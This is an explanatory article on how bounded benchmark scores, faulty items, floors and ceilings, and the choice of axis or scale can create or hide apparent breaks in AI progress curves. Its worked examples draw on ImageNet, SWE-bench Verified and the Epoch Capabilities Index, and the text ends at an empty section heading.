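# Real breaks and artifacts in AI benchmark curves: saturation, scale and choice of axis

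## What is a break in a benchmark curve, and why does a bounded score trace an S?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to test AI models. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right, so it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The scores of successive models, plotted by release date, form a curve. Much of the debate about how fast AI is progressing is about the shape of these curves, such as whether a particular curve turned upward in 2024 or whether another has flattened.

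The bends matter because forecasters extend the curves. If a bend marks a real change in how fast models improve, forecasters should give less weight to the scores from before it. If the bend comes only from how the score or the chart works, the old trend still holds, and dropping it needlessly discards most of the data.

Economists have studied how much less weight to give data from before a break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) treats a structural break as a change, at some date, in a regression's coefficients or in the variance of its noise. The standard response is to fit the model only to data from after the break, but the paper shows that this can be too strict. Older data bias the forecast but also make it less variable, because a trend estimated from three or four points is unstable. Keeping some of the older data helps when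 the break is small, when there are few observations since the break, or when the noise has grown. Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest using at least two to three observations per unknown parameter, which means four to six for a straight line (a level and a slope). Many AI benchmark series have ten points or fewer, so even after a real break, a forecaster will often do better to give the old trend less weight than to ignore it.

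### Breaks, jumps and kinks

A break is a change in the level or slope of a series that one smooth curve does not account for. A sudden change in level is a jump, and a sudden change in slope is a kink. A quantity that has been rising by 1 a year jumps if it rises by 3 in one year and then goes back to rising by 1 a year. It has a kink if it rises by 2 a year from some date on. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, calls a jump a "crash" and a kink a "join", and uses "full break" for a series that shows both at once.

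An S-shaped curve changes slope along its whole length but contains no break, because a single formula describes all of it. Fitting two straight lines to it will still produce a kink where they meet. That kink is an artifact, meaning an apparent break produced by the scale, the axis, the scoring rule or the fitted curve.

A regime change is a break caused by a change in how developers make progress, such as a new training method. The usual candidate is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested for this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting one line to reasoning models and a separate line to other models, which allowed for both a jump and a kink.

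By default, Epoch AI runs such tests on a frontier series, which includes only the scores of models that set a record when released, so the series can only go up. A year without a new record leaves a gap, and a gap followed by one strong release looks a lot like a jump.

### Where the S comes from

In a simplified picture, every item has a difficulty, every AI model has an ability on the same scale, and a model solves exactly those items whose difficulty is below its ability. The score is the share of items solved, so a small rise in ability increases the score by the share of items whose difficulties lie within that rise. If most difficulties are near the middle of the scale, with a few very easy items and a few very hard ones, steady growth in ability makes the score rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which traces an S.

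The questions' difficulties don't have to bunch around one level, though. If they are evenly spaced, the score climbs in a straight line until it reaches 100%, where the curve turns a sharp corner. If they fall into two clumps, such as school arithmetic and olympiad problems, the score stalls halfway while models cross the gap between them. An observer would see two leaps and a plateau even though ability grew at a constant rate.

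A lopsided spread of item difficulties gives a lopsided S. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) draw on research on human testing to claim that item difficulties are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of hard items that few people can solve. If ability grows steadily on that same scale, the score rises quickly at first and then slowly for years through the tail. But the logarithm of a log-normal quantity follows a symmetric bell curve, so if the logarithm of ability grows steadily, the S is symmetric. The long tail alone therefore doesn't determine which shape a given benchmark will show.

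Real models are also less tidy than the crude picture. They miss some easy items and get some hard ones, so it is better to give each model a probability of success that rises with its ability. The usual formula for this is the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x),

which runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to whole benchmarks:

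score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope stands for the spread of the items: the more tightly they bunch, the steeper the S. Ho and colleagues make no claim that the formula is a law. They began from the idea that a score rises about linearly with capability except where the test is far too hard or far too easy, and chose the S as the simplest smooth version of it. (Lucky guesses raise the floor and faulty items lower the ceiling, so in practice the S often runs between narrower limits than 0 and 100%.)

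The inverse of the logistic function converts a score p, written as a fraction, into its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 75% means odds of three to one and log-odds of about 1.1. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, at any score. If a score follows a logistic curve over time, its log-odds follow a straight line.

### Steady growth, read first as a take-off and then as a wall

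Suppose ability rises by exactly one log-odds unit a year, from −4 to +4.

| Year | Ability (log-odds) | Score | Gain over the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | +1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | +2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | +3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 8 | +4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

An observer in year 3 has seen gains of 2.9, 7.2 and 15.0 points, each more than double the one before, which looks like a take-off. If the gains kept doubling, the score would reach about 57% in year 4 and pass 100% in year 5. The observer's reading is reasonable, because a logistic curve is almost exponential near the bottom of its range (the score multiplies by 2.6, then 2.5, then 2.3), and with three or four noisy points nobody could tell the two curves apart.

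The series contains no break, but an observer in year 7 who has watched the yearly gain drop from 23.1 to 15.0 to 7.2 points might announce that progress has hit a wall. Over that last year, the error rate fell 60%, from 11.9% to 4.7%, and ability rose by one unit, as it had in every other year. Someone else who fits two straight lines to the data would get about 5 points a year for years 0 to 2 and 23 points a year for years 3 to 5, and might report a more than fourfold acceleration.

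The speed at which a benchmark fills up is just as easy to misread. If ability grows at the same rate but the slope is doubled, so that the items lie half as far apart in difficulty, the score goes from 12% to 88% in two years instead of the four in the table. Ho and colleagues warn that, because the slopes are unknown in advance, a run of benchmarks that saturate in quick succession is weak evidence that models are improving faster. The newer tests may simply cover a narrower range of difficulty.

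Actual benchmark series trace an S only some of the time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) to the running record on each of five benchmarks up to December 2025. He compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic curve scored best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a fitted ceiling of 94%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a fitted ceiling of 92%. The straight line scored best on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. The Gompertz curve scored best on HumanEval, a programming test, but its fitted ceiling was 104%, which no model can reach.

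The logistic and the straight line did about equally well on most of the benchmarks. They scored 25.9 and 27.0 on MMLU, and 44.3 and 43.5 on GSM8K, where lower is better. The difference was clear only on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic did better (16.7 against 29.6), and on MATH, where the line did (36.0 against 43.5). There were also few data points. The logistic Krakauer fitted has four parameters, which by Pesaran and Timmermann's rule of thumb require at least eight to twelve points. MMLU has seven, and the other four series have between eight and ten. The middle of an S also looks like a straight line when the data cover little of either end. So Krakauer's results are only weak evidence against the difficulty account, but they do show that a single benchmark rarely has enough data to determine the shape of its curve.

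Scores near the ends of the S make the headlines, but they carry the least information. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect with a toy model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, determines an AI model's general capability to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. The S is about five times flatter near 95% than at its midpoint, so the same error in the score corresponds to about five times the error in estimated ability. As the post notes, a factor of five is too high because scores tend to vary less near the ends. If the only noise came from which items the test happens to contain, the factor would be about 2.3.

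Saturation is the flattening of scores as models near the highest score a benchmark allows. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. It uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models bunch together well below the ceiling. The distinction matters when looking for breaks because the S-curve accounts for bunching at 97% but not at 40%.

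Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, but that count depends heavily on how they calculate noise. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise, which they calculate using the square root of the number of test items so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the first model scores 95% and the fifth 90% on a 500-item test, the index is 0.67, which they call "moderate". Using all 500 items in the formula would lower it to about 0.0001, or "very low". When they used the full item counts for the whole set, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. The index also ignores the distance to the ceiling, so a benchmark where progress has stalled below the ceiling can also score high.

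### What else can bend a curve

A bounded scale can bend a benchmark curve by compressing steady growth into an S. The choice of horizontal axis can also produce a bend, because a series that is smooth when plotted against training compute will bend when plotted against time if developers start adding compute faster. Other bends can come from faulty items, a changed test set-up or a scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success. The process behind the scores may also have changed, and only a bend with this cause is a regime change.

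More than one of these can act on the same curve. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that many developers used as their main coding test. In February 2026, OpenAI noted in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much larger early gains, and asked whether the models or the dataset explained the slowdown. A ceiling at 100% explains little of it, since a logistic curve at 80% still climbs at 64% of its top speed. But OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. An honest solver would therefore reach a ceiling near 84%, and under that ceiling a logistic curve at 80.9% has slowed to about an eighth of its top speed.

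So the flattening could be mostly an artifact. It is hard to be more definite because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that other correct answers fail, which raises scores for a reason unrelated to skill. The test set-up has also changed. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed" and notes there that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems, in February 2026. A jump in Epoch AI's series at that date might not reflect any improvement in the models.

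OpenAI advised developers to move to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It has since audited that benchmark too, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If correct solutions fail on most of those tasks, scores should begin to flatten somewhere below 70%, however fast the models are improving.

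## When does the log-odds scale remove a bend, and when does it reveal one?

The practice of plotting log-odds against time comes from the study of markets. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, looked at how new products displace old ones. In their model, a newcomer's growth slows as the market still left to win shrinks: a product with market share f grows by a fraction k(1 − f) a year. Written as an equation, that is

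(df/dt) / (f(1 − f)) = k,

and the left-hand side is the rate at which the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), change. So the share traces an S while its log-odds climb in a straight line with slope k. With k = 0.5, a product takes about nine years to go from 10% of the market to 90%. Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

The same plot is a quick check on a benchmark. If a bend in the raw scores comes only from the squeeze near 0% and 100%, converting the scores to log-odds removes it. If the points still bend, there must be another cause, but it need not be a change in the speed of progress. A market share can run from 0 to 100% and usually reflects a great many sales, whereas a benchmark may have narrower limits, only a few hundred items, and a mix of very easy and very hard ones. Any of these can bend the log-odds even while models improve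 steadily.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose that guessing alone earns a score g, and that faulty items cap the score at c. The usual correction stretches the range between the two so that it runs from 0 to 1, by replacing p with (p − g)/(c − g). The log-odds then simplify to

ln((p − g)/(c − p)),

which compares the distance from the floor with the distance left to the ceiling.

A score that rises from 85% to 93% gains 0.85 log-odds units if the ceiling is 100%. If 5% of the items are faulty, the same rise is worth 1.70 units, because the distance to the ceiling shrinks fivefold, from 10 points to 2. With clean items it only about halves, from 15 points to 7. Here is an invented series that ends with that rise:

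| Year | Score | Log-odds, ceiling 100% | Gain | Log-odds, ceiling 95% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | | 0.11 | |
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.73 | 0.89 | 2.14 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 93% | 2.59 | 0.85 | 3.84 | 1.70 |

Progress is steady if all the items are clean, but if 5% are faulty, it speeds up, and the last year's gain is almost twice the first year's. The scores are identical in both cases, so only an audit of the items can settle which reading is right. The audit has to be precise, because the last gain would be 1.39 units with a ceiling of 96% and 2.29 with a ceiling of 94%.

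The opposite mistake is to ignore a real ceiling. If models improve steadily towards a 95% ceiling but the analyst assumes it is 100%, the log-odds level off at 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, so progress appears to stall even on a log-odds plot.

Ignoring the floor, the score that guessing alone would earn, makes steady progress near it look like acceleration. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the floor is 25%. Suppose that ability, measured by log-odds corrected for the floor, rises by exactly one unit a year from −4 to 0. The score goes from 26% to 29%, 34%, 45% and 63%, and the uncorrected log-odds rise by 0.11, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.70. The yearly gain appears to grow more than sixfold only because the floor was ignored.

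Epoch AI makes both corrections in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero, and rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest possible score is one. The second correction can be large. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its main problems (Tiers 1 to 3), which puts the ceiling at 57%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 27% on those problems, which becomes 47% after rescaling.

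Neither correction is exact. Dividing by 57% assumes that models fail every faulty item, but a model may pass some of them, for instance by giving the same wrong answer as the answer key. The floor can also be wrong, because Epoch AI has found models that score below the guessing rate when they format their answers incorrectly. For such a model, p − g is negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

Other groups correct only one end of the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, sets a fixed guessing floor for each benchmark but leaves the ceiling at 100%. It lists adjusting the ceiling as future work, because a curve fitted without that adjustment can make saturation look like extreme difficulty.

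### Noise near the ends

A score of p on n items has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near p, a small change in the score changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the log-odds:

1/√(n p(1 − p)).

With 200 items, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. At 99% it is about 0.7, but the formula is only rough there because a model would be expected to make just two mistakes.

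So a bend near the top of a log-odds plot needs more evidence than an equal bend in the middle. If one model scores 95% on 200 items and the next scores 97%, the log-odds gain is 0.53, as much as a rise from 50% to 63%. But the first gain comes from making six mistakes where the earlier model made ten, and it is about as large as its own standard error. The rise from 50% to 63% is 2.6 times its standard error. (Models that answer the same items share some of their luck, so the noise in a comparison is usually a little smaller than this.)

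An ordinary straight-line fit to log-odds gives scores of 50% and 95% the same weight. It is better to weight each point by n p(1 − p), where n is the number of questions and p is the score. For the same number of questions, a score of 95% then gets about a fifth of the weight of a score of 50%.

Perfect scores are a bigger problem, because their log-odds are infinite. One common fix adds half an item to both the right and wrong counts, which turns 200 out of 200 into log-odds of 6.0. For the ECI, Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% (see its *Methodology*), which corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. The gap between the two results is as large as a whole year's gain in the table above, so switching conventions could create or remove a kink at the last point when the log-odds are plotted directly.

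Prompts, scaffolds and reasoning settings also add noise to scores, on top of the noise from the choice of items. Epoch AI therefore estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, starting from the assumption that scores near 50% on a typical benchmark scatter by around 10 points. Sampling 200 items would by itself produce a scatter of only 3.5 points.

### Easy and hard items in one test

The log-odds scale doesn't remove the false plateau that appears when a test has a group of easy items and a group of hard ones, because the score is the average of two S-curves. For example, half the items might be easy and half hard, with difficulties eight log-odds units apart, while ability rises by two units a year.

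| Year | Easy half | Hard half | Score | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 6.0% | −2.76 | |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | −1.10 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 44.2% | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 | 1.66 |

The yearly gain falls by a factor of seven and then recovers, even though the rate of progress is constant. The score plateaus near 50% around year 4 because the easy half is saturated and the hard half has barely started. An observer that year would have no reason to suspect saturation, since 50% is far from either end of the scale. Noise doesn't explain the plateau, because log-odds are most precise in the middle of the range.

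The cure is to convert each group separately, and real scores show how much that can matter. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 92% on the school problems of GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a competition for strong high-school students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 7% on the competition problems. If a benchmark had consisted of equal parts of the two, GPT-4 would have scored about 47%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have scored at most 54% even with every school problem right. That is a gain of no more than 0.3 log-odds units in fifteen months. On the competition problems alone, the gain was about 2 units. (With scores this low, rounding to whole percentages means it could have been anything from 1.5 to 2.8.)

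Separating the groups removes the plateau in this example but not the jump that ended it. In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 47% on the competition problems at its high setting, 2.5 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier. The mixture of school and competition problems can't explain this jump, because it appears within the competition problems alone. Still, one model's score on one test is weak evidence that progress as a whole sped up.

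### ImageNet: from one jump to a lasting change of slope

So far, the bends have disappeared with the right correction. In the results of the ImageNet contest, log-odds bring out a bend that the raw scores hide. ImageNet was a yearly competition, first held in 2010, in which programs labelled photographs. A program made five guesses for each image, and an image counted as an error if none of the five was right. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won by a wide margin. These are the errors of the winning entries, with the log-odds of their accuracy:

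| Year | Error | Fall in error (points) | Log-odds of accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 0.93 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 3.30 | 0.66 |

In percentage points, the ImageNet challenge's winning error rate looks like it made a jump in 2012 and then improved more slowly. AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 points that year, and no later winner cut it by much more than half that. In log-odds there is no slowdown, since AlexNet's gain of 0.57 is close to the yearly average of 0.56 from 2012 to 2015, and the two largest gains came in 2014 and 2015. If 2012 had been a one-time jump, later gains should have fallen back towards the 0.12 of 2011. They stayed three to five times as large, which fits a kink, meaning a lasting increase in the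 rate of improvement.

The distortions described above don't account for this. With a thousand categories, five random guesses succeed 0.5% of the time, so the floor hardly matters. The contest used at least 100,000 test images, so the standard error of the log-odds stays below 0.02. The ceiling is less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better of the human annotators. The 2015 winner's error rate was already below that, low enough for a few wrong labels to matter. But if 1% of the images had labels that no sensible program could match, the gain in 2015 would be 0.83 instead of 0.66, making the contrast with 2011 larger.

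The estimate of the slope before 2012 is weak because it rests on a single interval. If the yearly gains all followed a bell curve around one constant average, with the spread seen in the last four, a gain that differs from the others as much as the one in 2011 would occur a little less than one time in twenty. But nobody picked out the first interval in advance, and the chance that any one of the five gains would stand out this much is about one in five. The data are good evidence that AlexNet's gain was normal by the standards of the years that followed, but much weaker evidence that progress was slower before it.

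In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a group that researches AI progress, estimated how many years of progress at the earlier rate AlexNet delivered at once. The group got 3 years using the raw error rate, 4 years using the logarithm of the error and 6 years using one divided by the error. It thought the last two more plausible because it expected cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet did not reach the study's ten-year threshold on any of these scales.

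AI Impacts didn't test log-odds, but its calculation is easy to extend to that scale. The raw error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and 9.4 points in 2012, so the 2012 drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the 2011 rate. Subtracting the year that actually passed leaves 2.9 years, in line with AI Impacts' figure of 3. The same steps in log-odds give 3.7 years, close to the result for the logarithm of the error, because the two scales almost coincide when errors are rare.

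All of these figures divide by the progress made in 2011, so any uncertainty in that progress affects them all. If the 2011 winner had made 27.0% errors instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's lead on the raw scale would have been nearly 8 years instead of 3. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous" and treats it as linear for simplicity. The study also stops at 2012, so it can measure the size of a possible jump but can't detect a kink.

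The better evidence for a regime change is that the programs began to work differently. AlexNet replaced hand-designed image features with a deep network that learned its own, and the winners of the following years did the same. Because this change of method coincides with the bend, it partly makes up for having only one earlier interval to compare against.

### From one benchmark to many

Even a perfectly corrected benchmark covers only a few years before it saturates. To get a longer series, Epoch AI joins benchmarks together using the logistic formula from Ho and colleagues. In log-odds, the formula becomes

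log-odds of the score = α(C − D),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is a Fisher-Pry plot with capability in place of the date, and each benchmark has its own straight line.

Models that have taken more than one test let us link the lines for different benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. The model is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two units below the new one's, so the benchmarks are four units apart. A stronger model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is level with its difficulty, and therefore four units above the old one's. Its expected score on the old benchmark is 98%, even if nobody has run it on that test.

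The scores alone don't determine the capability scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A model's capability is therefore its predicted log-odds on WinoGrande. GPT-5 is at 2.65, a predicted score of 93%, and the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, or 83%. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The choice of anchors doesn't affect whether a break appears, because shifting or stretching the whole scale evenly can't create or remove a kink.

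Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The fit estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The anchor fixes two of these numbers, leaving 253 free parameters, with about five scores for each. The method fits the scores themselves, not their log-odds, so a result of 99% can't dominate just because its log-odds are extreme. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the capabilities fall on a straight line when plotted against time, the method hasn't forced them to. The ECI has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability.

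The slopes matter when comparing log-odds across tests. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same rate of improvement would therefore raise the log-odds on ARC-AGI more than two and a half times as fast. An analyst who followed WeirdML until it saturated and then continued the chart with ARC-AGI would find a large kink at the switch, even if each series was straight.

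It is hard to estimate the difficulty of a benchmark on which every model does badly. Suppose that a model with an ECI of 150 scores 5% on a new test. Its log-odds are −2.94, and the equation gives only the product of the test's slope and the gap between the model's ECI and the test's difficulty. The difficulty is 164 if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI, and 187 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. A second, weaker model could in principle distinguish the two cases, but one with an ECI of 145 would score 1.8% in the first and 3.4% in the second, a difference of about one problem on a 50-problem test.

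Ho and colleagues warn of this for the newest benchmarks in their data. Most of the scores were on the flat part of the S, so the difficulty estimates were very uncertain and, they thought, probably somewhat too high. These estimates become more certain only when better models reach the steep part. Epoch AI notes that the later scores can also slightly shift the capability estimates of older models, because the fit estimates everything jointly. It now includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of the model's corrected scores lie between 10% and 90%.

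A stitched series can still bend for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress. The model uses average scores, so it fits a single smooth S-curve even to a benchmark that combines a group of easy questions with a group of hard ones. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, although the answers are the same. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of frontier progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, but 95% of the results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. Changes of that size between editions of an index could come from the selection of tests.

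The assumption that one number can describe a model is also only roughly true. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. That is high enough to make a single index useful, but developers do specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images. If developers shifted their effort towards skills that the index covers well, the index could rise faster without matching gains in other skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four skills and predicts held-out scores much better. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled in, and the fit settled on one set of skills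 only after the team added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones.

Ho and colleagues also tested the assumption of an S-shaped curve by replacing the logistic with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle of the range but differ near the ends. Going from 95% to 99% takes about ten times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 54% on the logistic curve, but the same amount on the cut-off line.

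## Can a change of speed be real if the vertical scale is a choice?

The logistic curve and the cut-off line fit about equally well, so distances on a capability scale depend partly on which one the analyst chooses. This is a problem for any claim that progress sped up, because speed is distance divided by time.

Lewis (2026) turned this into a general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Lewis wants an interval scale, on which a one-unit step is the same amount of change wherever it starts, as with degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, we can say that one model is better than another, but not that progress is steady, exponential or slowing. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better.

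Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists revealing changes in the pace of progress among the index's possible uses. Lewis objects that distances on the index depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of its own shape, the benchmark scores determine the order of the models but not the gaps between them. IQ has a similar problem because classical tests convert ranks into a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

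Better benchmarks would solve only part of this problem. If they all had the same slope, one unit of capability would add the same log-odds on every test, which would give a real interval scale. But that scale would measure success at answering test questions, and nobody knows how that converts into, say, skill at mathematics.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The research organisation METR estimates it mainly from software tasks. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, made an earlier version of the objection but was more relaxed about time horizons because they have a natural unit. Lewis replies that minutes give absurd results if we treat them as units of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. On that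 scale, the 426-minute gain from a single version update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis thinks the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. For example, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times as capable. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes may be the better unit for estimating how much work AI could take over.

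### The same models on two scales

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability estimates, C, into time horizons in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

They fitted it on about 60% of the models that had both numbers, kept the rest for checking, and reported an R² of 0.85 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). Here is what the formula gives for four of their models:

| Model | Capability | Step | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | Step |
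|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 3.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 14.7 | 11 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 | 135 |

The first and last steps are equal in capability, but in minutes the last is about twelve times as large. The same happens over time, because the frontier in this dataset rose by about 0.55 capability units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. Starting from GPT-4's level, the horizon would grow by 25 minutes in the first year, about 3 hours in the second and 24 hours in the third. The same progress looks steady when charted in capability units and appears to be accelerating sharply when charted in minutes, and the formula converts either chart into the other.

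*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses this problem in psychology experiments where a treatment seems to help one group more than another. In an invented example, a lesson raises one class's test score from 50% to 70% and another's from 80% to 95%. The first class gained more in percentage points (20 against 15), but the second gained more in log-odds (1.56 against 0.85), and on some scale between the two the gains are equal. If we know only that scores rise with learning, we can't tell from them which class learned more.

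Changing the scale can't remove some differences. If both classes had started at 50%, and the first had reached 70% and the second 80%, the second would have gained more on every increasing scale.

### What survives a change of scale

Let y = f(t) be the measured series. Let g be a smooth, increasing function that converts y to another scale and whose slope is never zero. By the chain rule, the slope of the series on the new scale is

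g′(y) × f′(t),

and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is

g″(y) × f′(t)² + g′(y) × f″(t).

The first term comes from the curvature of the new scale, and the second comes from the curvature of the original series. An analyst who is free to choose g can make the two cancel. For a smooth series whose slope is always positive, the simplest choice is to let g be the inverse of f, so that g(f(t)) = t, a straight line. Taking the logarithm of an exponential curve or the log-odds of a logistic curve does this, up to a constant shift and stretch. The same method can turn any such series into any other, so whether a single smooth series is accelerating depends on the scale.

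Unlike a change of speed, a jump from one level to a higher one remains after applying g, because g sends the two levels to different values. But its size relative to the rest of the series can change a lot. For example, AI Impacts put AlexNet's lead at 3, 4 or 6 years of earlier progress, depending on the scale.

At a kink, the level is the same just before and just after the slope changes. Changing the vertical scale therefore multiplies both slopes by the same number, g′(y), and their ratio stays the same. Suppose capability on Ho and colleagues' scale grows by 0.4 a year until it reaches 2.0 and by 0.8 a year afterwards. The formula converts these slopes to 24 and 49 minutes a year at the kink, so the speed still doubles.

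This works only at the kink itself. In this example, the horizon was growing by about 5.5 minutes a year one year before the kink and by about 930 minutes a year one year after it. An analyst who compared those two speeds would report a speed-up of almost 170 times, while the capability scale shows a doubling. Comparing average slopes over long periods before and after a break has the same weakness.

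The result also requires g to be smooth. A scale with a corner, such as one made by switching from WeirdML to ARC-AGI partway through a chart, can create a kink or hide one. A test can also create a jump. Vaintrob gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems. That could be a real leap in mathematical ability, or the problems could be similar and all have depended on one missing skill. No rescaling of the scores removes the jump, but it may still be weak evidence about general ability.

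### Why a dozen points are rarely enough

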